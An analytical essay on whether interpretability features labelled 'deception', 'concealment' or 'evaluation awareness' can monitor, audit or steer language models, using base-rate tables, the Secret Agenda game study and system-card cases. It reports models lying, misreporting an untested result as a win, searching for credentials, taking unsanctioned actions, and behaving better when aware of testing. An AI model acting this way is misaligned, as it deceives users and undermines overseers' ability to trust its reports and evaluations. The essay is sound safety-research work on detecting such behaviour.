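If a feature's 20 strongest activations all come from real cases, a researcher who reads only those will be confident in the label and miss any false alarms among the weaker activations.

The numbers are invented but realistic. The 1 in 10,000 matches Anthropic's figure of 0.01%, and a 1% false-alarm rate can result from how researchers choose a cutoff. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that flags training transcripts with 99th-percentile activations. A cutoff at the 99th percentile of harmless transcripts flags 1% of them by definition.

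There are ways to improve on 0.9%. This table uses the same million conversations:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fires | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The feature exceeds a higher cutoff, which 50% of real cases and 0.01% of the rest reach | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| The feature fires and a second, independent check with the same error rates agrees | 81 | 100 | 45% |

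The higher cutoff works only if real cases activate the feature more strongly than harmless text does. If a spy novel activates a "deception" feature more than the model's own lie does, raising the cutoff removes the lie before the novel. The second check works only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, and two features labelled from the same kind of story would probably share many false alarms.

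Even the simple rule can be useful as a filter. It reduces a million conversations to about 10,000, in which real cases are about 90 times as common as in the full set. A slower, more accurate method can then examine the remaining conversations.

### Deception and persona features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and finding features related to deception, power-seeking and other dangerous behavior. They called the work preliminary and warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. The warning still applies, since any model that can follow a detective story probably has to represent lying.

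*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, first identified a feature by its effect on the model. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and it also behaves badly on unrelated tasks. The researchers looked for features that could cause this and found that turning up feature 10 steered the original model towards misalignment more than turning up any other feature did.

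They then used several kinds of evidence to label the feature. The pretraining documents that activated it most contained quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), those that activated it most tried to change which character the model was playing. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they activated the feature artificially. They called it a "toxic persona" feature because it was consistently linked to distinct characters, which suggested that it represented a character rather than a single trait such as toxicity.

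Starting from the effect partly avoids the problem that misaligned behavior is rare, because the researchers could produce it themselves instead of waiting for it to appear in a dataset. But this doesn't show that the feature would make a good monitor. If villains' dialogue activates the feature most, it may also fire when a user asks for help with a novel.

The choice between the labels "toxic persona" and "toxicity" can also be tested. If the feature represents toxicity, it should activate on an insult in a neutral court report but not on a villain politely ordering coffee. If it represents a persona, the villain's polite order might activate it more than the court report.

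### The Secret Agenda study

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether features labelled as deceptive fire when a model itself lies. They adapted a board game with secret roles. The model reads an invented record of the earlier rounds, in which it secretly leads the Fascist team, and the other players then demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a truthful answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

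The team looked at features from a public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies, and neither did the features for political falsehoods and misinformation in the news. These features also did not activate on selected examples of a model concealing insider trading. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

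That one success is weaker evidence than it appears, because the game revolves around secret roles and the feature might fire just as strongly when an honest player speaks. A fair test would compare the feature's activation on the lie "I am a Liberal" with its activation on the same sentence from a model that was dealt a Liberal card.

The silent features' labels clearly failed to predict when the features would fire, at least for this kind of lie. It is less clear how much this matters for lies outside a game. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the lie follows the user's instructions and deceives only imaginary opponents. A feature for misleading the user could reasonably stay silent here. But labels such as "deception and manipulation" cover both kinds of lie, and a monitoring team that relied on them wouldn't have expected a difference. The samples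 were also small, at 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

The researchers also tried to stop the lying by steering more than 100 deception-related features, this time in Llama 3.3 70B. Turning the features down as far as the software allowed didn't stop the lies, and neither did turning them up. In one version of the game, where the teams were snails and slugs, the model kept claiming "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the slugs.

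For comparison, turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked for at least some topics. The failure to steer with the deception features fits the idea that they represent deception as a topic, but redundancy among features could also explain it. The features' inactivity during lies is therefore stronger evidence against using them as monitors than the failed steering is.

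In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ran 149 prompts about insider trading through Llama models. Without using the labels, they compared each feature's average activation when the model carried out the trade and when it refused. The two groups separated visibly. The features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "trade execution code patterns" and "securities market regulation". These describe the language of trading, so the separation may come from wording and format. The researchers also picked the features using the same prompts, and with 65,000 features to choose from, some would differ by chance. Testing the chosen features on new prompts would show how much of the separation was due to chance.

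### Medical advice and one dismissive word

Arora and colleagues used ADAG, their automated circuit-tracing method, on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medication advice. Earlier work had produced 150 variants of the prompt with similar meanings, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the wording.

ADAG traced each variant from the last token before the answer and sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. For each group, Arora and colleagues calculated how closely its attribution tracked the share of harmful answers across the variants. They then went back to the original prompt, set each group to zero or doubled it, and had a language model judge 50 answers per setting. These are the five groups they report:

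| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers with the group at zero | With the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

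The first group responds to a single dismissive word in the prompt, which has nothing to do with medicine. Removing the group cut harmful answers from 28% to 12%, and doubling it raised them to 90%. With 50 answers per setting, the drop is only about two standard errors, so the rise is more convincing.

Tracing the causes connected those 23 neurons with medical harm. Labelling by top-activating inputs would probably have missed the connection, because a reader who saw the neurons firing on words of ridicule would have had no reason to suspect it, and a search for features labelled "dangerous advice" would not have found them.

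The other rows show why a label from a trace still needs to be tested by intervention. Setting the "unsafe pill advice framing" group to zero doubled the harmful answers, although its label might lead someone to suppress it to make the model safer. Doubling the group's activation also seems to have increased harmful answers. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, although its label and negative correlation both suggest that removing it would be dangerous. Removing "urgent medication reminders" also eliminated them. Arora and colleagues think this group handles general instruction-following here, so without it the model may have stopped doing what the prompt asked.

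The labels describe variants of a single prompt, and the same neurons could do something different on other prompts. The dismissive word is also common in harmless text, so a monitor that flagged it would have the base-rate problem. The finding is more useful for repairing the model or writing new test prompts than for monitoring. The percentages also depend on the judge. The one used in the earlier work rated only 5.5% of the answers to the original prompt as harmful.

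### Concealment and evaluation awareness in system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, now include evidence from inside the model. This evidence often concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only in tests, every other safety result would be less reliable.

According to *Section 4b*, from the same digest, Anthropic used an automated pipeline to find sparse-autoencoder features for deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress in Claude Mythos Preview, and to monitor samples of training transcripts with them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during episodes in which the model did things such as searching a computer's memory for credentials.

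These are cases of the model's own behavior, which web text lacks. But a feature's activity during bad episodes is not enough to establish what it represents. A feature labelled "concealment" might be active whenever the model handles passwords, even with permission. Comparing the bad episodes with ones in which the model did the same technical work legitimately would help to test this.

A label can also sound harmless when the feature isn't. Anthropic derived vectors for emotions from stories about characters who felt them, then added the vectors to the model's state. Positive emotions increased destructive actions, while negative ones reduced them. Someone choosing which features to monitor from their labels would probably not have picked the positive emotions.

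#### Translating states into text

Later cards rely heavily on tools that translate the model's internal state at a token into text, such as the natural language autoencoder. These tools remove the need for a fixed label per feature, but each translation needs checking in the same way. Training rewards a translation if a second component can rebuild the state from it, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in it is true. *White-Box Interpretability* warns that an earlier tool of this kind may confabulate, but adds that Anthropic treats consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence. That rule guards against random errors, but it helps less if the tool guesses from the surrounding text, because the tool could then make the same wrong guess at every position.

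For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator the transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had flagged, along with these translations. The investigator looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs. The translations at those tokens described the result as invented, which was certainly correct because the model had no tool for running code. But the translation tool could have inferred this from the conversation, as a careful reader would, so the case doesn't prove that the model's state marked the claim as false. A better test would be to translate the same sentence in a session where the model had run the game.

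Another case is harder to check. In a long simulated conversation with a dependent user, the model behaved well and nobody mentioned grading, but the translations repeatedly described a graded exercise. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test. This supports the translations a little, although the earlier states could have been about something else. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and all of them had already raised concern, so they can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. Anthropic didn't consider the findings signs of significant misalignment.

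Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes reckless or destructive actions. Such analyses can find information about rule-breaking in the model's internal state, but only an intervention could show that the model uses that information.

#### Mythos 5.2

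*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, the version from November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioral audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

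The high scores are causal claims, but they rest on a judge's reading of the evidence. cheema complains that the card gives little estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognizes a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. Repeating the audit with the awareness suppressed would measure the effect directly. The table of contents of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview lists such an experiment, on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness.

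Changing the prompt is another way to study the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The main comparison uses a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

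The experiment's setup would be a good way to test a feature, although the experiment itself involved none. A feature labelled "evaluation awareness" should activate more when the line is present. If the line also affects behavior through that feature, turning the feature down while keeping the line should move the rate back towards 34%.

### Evidence for monitoring, auditing and steering

A monitor runs on ordinary traffic, so it mainly needs a very low false-alarm rate there and a high detection rate on real cases. In principle it can work even if its feature is mislabelled. If the model always used the same phrase when it lied, a feature for the phrase would detect the lies. But that feature would miss lies told without the phrase, so anyone who wants the monitor to work on new kinds of input needs to know what drives the feature. If people are trying to evade the monitor, it also needs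 to be tested on inputs written to evade it.

An audit examines a particular model or incident, often after something has gone wrong, so the base rate of bad behavior is much higher. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. A feature with the error rates from the base-rate example would fire in about 8.1 of the 9 bad runs and 0.34 of the other 34, so 96% of its alarms would be right. The real share would probably be lower, because the harmless runs also involved hacking and would probably set off more false alarms than ordinary conversations do.

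Auditors can follow up a false alarm by reading the transcript. A silent feature is more dangerous because auditors may stop looking. Silence is reassuring only if the feature is known to fire on most real cases, and the features in the Secret Agenda study would not have met that requirement. An auditor who wants to explain an incident also needs to know the upstream causes, as in the medical-advice case.

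Steering depends on a feature's effects. The label for what activates it can be vague or even wrong, as long as turning the feature up or down reliably changes the behavior and leaves the model's other abilities intact. There is better evidence for using OpenAI's persona feature for steering than for monitoring. Both directions need testing, because the group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" seemed to make harmful answers more common whether the researchers turned it up or down.

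### Checking a candidate "deception" feature

Suppose an automated pipeline has labelled a feature "deception" and a safety team wants to know whether to trust the label. It makes sense to start with easy checks that could rule the label out, and to save the scarcest evidence for last.

#### Full activation range

The team can start by running the model on a large sample of ordinary conversations and recording how often the feature fires. If it fires in 1% of them, it can't be a monitor on its own, whatever it represents. They should then read examples from every level of activation, separating the model's own words from text it was given. A feature that fires on users' crime novels but never on the model's answers probably represents a topic. This check is quick, but it can't show much about how the feature responds to real deception, because the sample will contain few or no cases.

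#### Contrast pairs

The next step is to write inputs on which rival labels disagree. Three plausible labels make these predictions:

| What the model does | "The text is about deception" | "The statement is false" | "The model is deceiving its user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes a news report about fraud | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Claims to have run a test that it never ran | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
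| Makes the same claim after running the test | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Gets a date wrong by mistake | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire |

The second and third rows are the most valuable pair because the model writes the same sentence in both, so the wording can't explain any difference between them. The board game provides another such pair, since the model claims to be a Liberal in two games and the claim is true in only one. The game also separates lying to other players on the user's instructions from lying to the user, and the team may not want to treat these two kinds of lying alike.

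Another source of examples is MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with the belief it states without pressure. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed instructions to assert conspiracy theories that its reasoning had recognized as false. These falsehoods were not honest mistakes, though the instructions again invited them.

The team should use many pairs of true and false claims, on varied subjects, because a feature that separates true from false claims about software tests may not do so for claims about money.

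#### Upstream causes

If the feature passes, the team can trace what drove it in both halves of a pair. In the software test example, the cause should include something about the missing run. If the difference comes instead from a feature for sessions without tools, the labelled feature passed by luck and will miss lies told in sessions with tools.

The team should also look for large fixed weights into the feature that never matter in the collected data, since these may suggest new inputs to test. When a trace consists mostly of transcoder errors, as it did for the malware request with scrambled letters, the cause remains unknown and the example shouldn't count as evidence for the label.

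#### Downstream effects

The team can then turn the feature down while the model is lying and up while it is telling the truth, and do the same with random features of similar strength. Reading the answers matters as much as counting them. An honest answer in place of a lie would be good evidence that the feature contributes to lying. If the model only avoids words such as "trick" and "betray", the feature affects vocabulary. If the text becomes incoherent, as it often did when DeLeeuw and colleagues changed features for the model's identity in the game, the result is little evidence either way.

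A feature with no effect on the model's output may still be a good monitor. It could activate when a statement is false without helping to produce the statement. A team that plans to steer the model should reject the feature at this point, but a team that only plans to monitor the model can continue.

#### Held-out real cases

The last check uses real incidents that played no part in choosing or labelling the feature. The team should settle the label and the cutoff before looking at these incidents, because an incident used to adjust either one can no longer test it.

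A single incident like the hacking exercise can establish little about a feature, even one labelled "unsanctioned action", a label that fits the incident better than "deception". If the feature fired in 8 of the 9 bad runs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 52% to nearly 100%. If it did not fire in any of the 34 other runs, that would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 8%. For a behavior that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% makes about half of the alarms wrong, and showing that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. It is easy to collect that many harmless conversations but hard to collect as many real cases.

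Staged cases can fill part of the gap. However, peralice's result suggests that recent models may behave differently when told about a test, so a feature that seems to detect staged lies may partly be detecting the staging. Running honest and dishonest versions of each scenario, with and without a line that reveals the test, would help separate the feature's response to lying from its response to staging.
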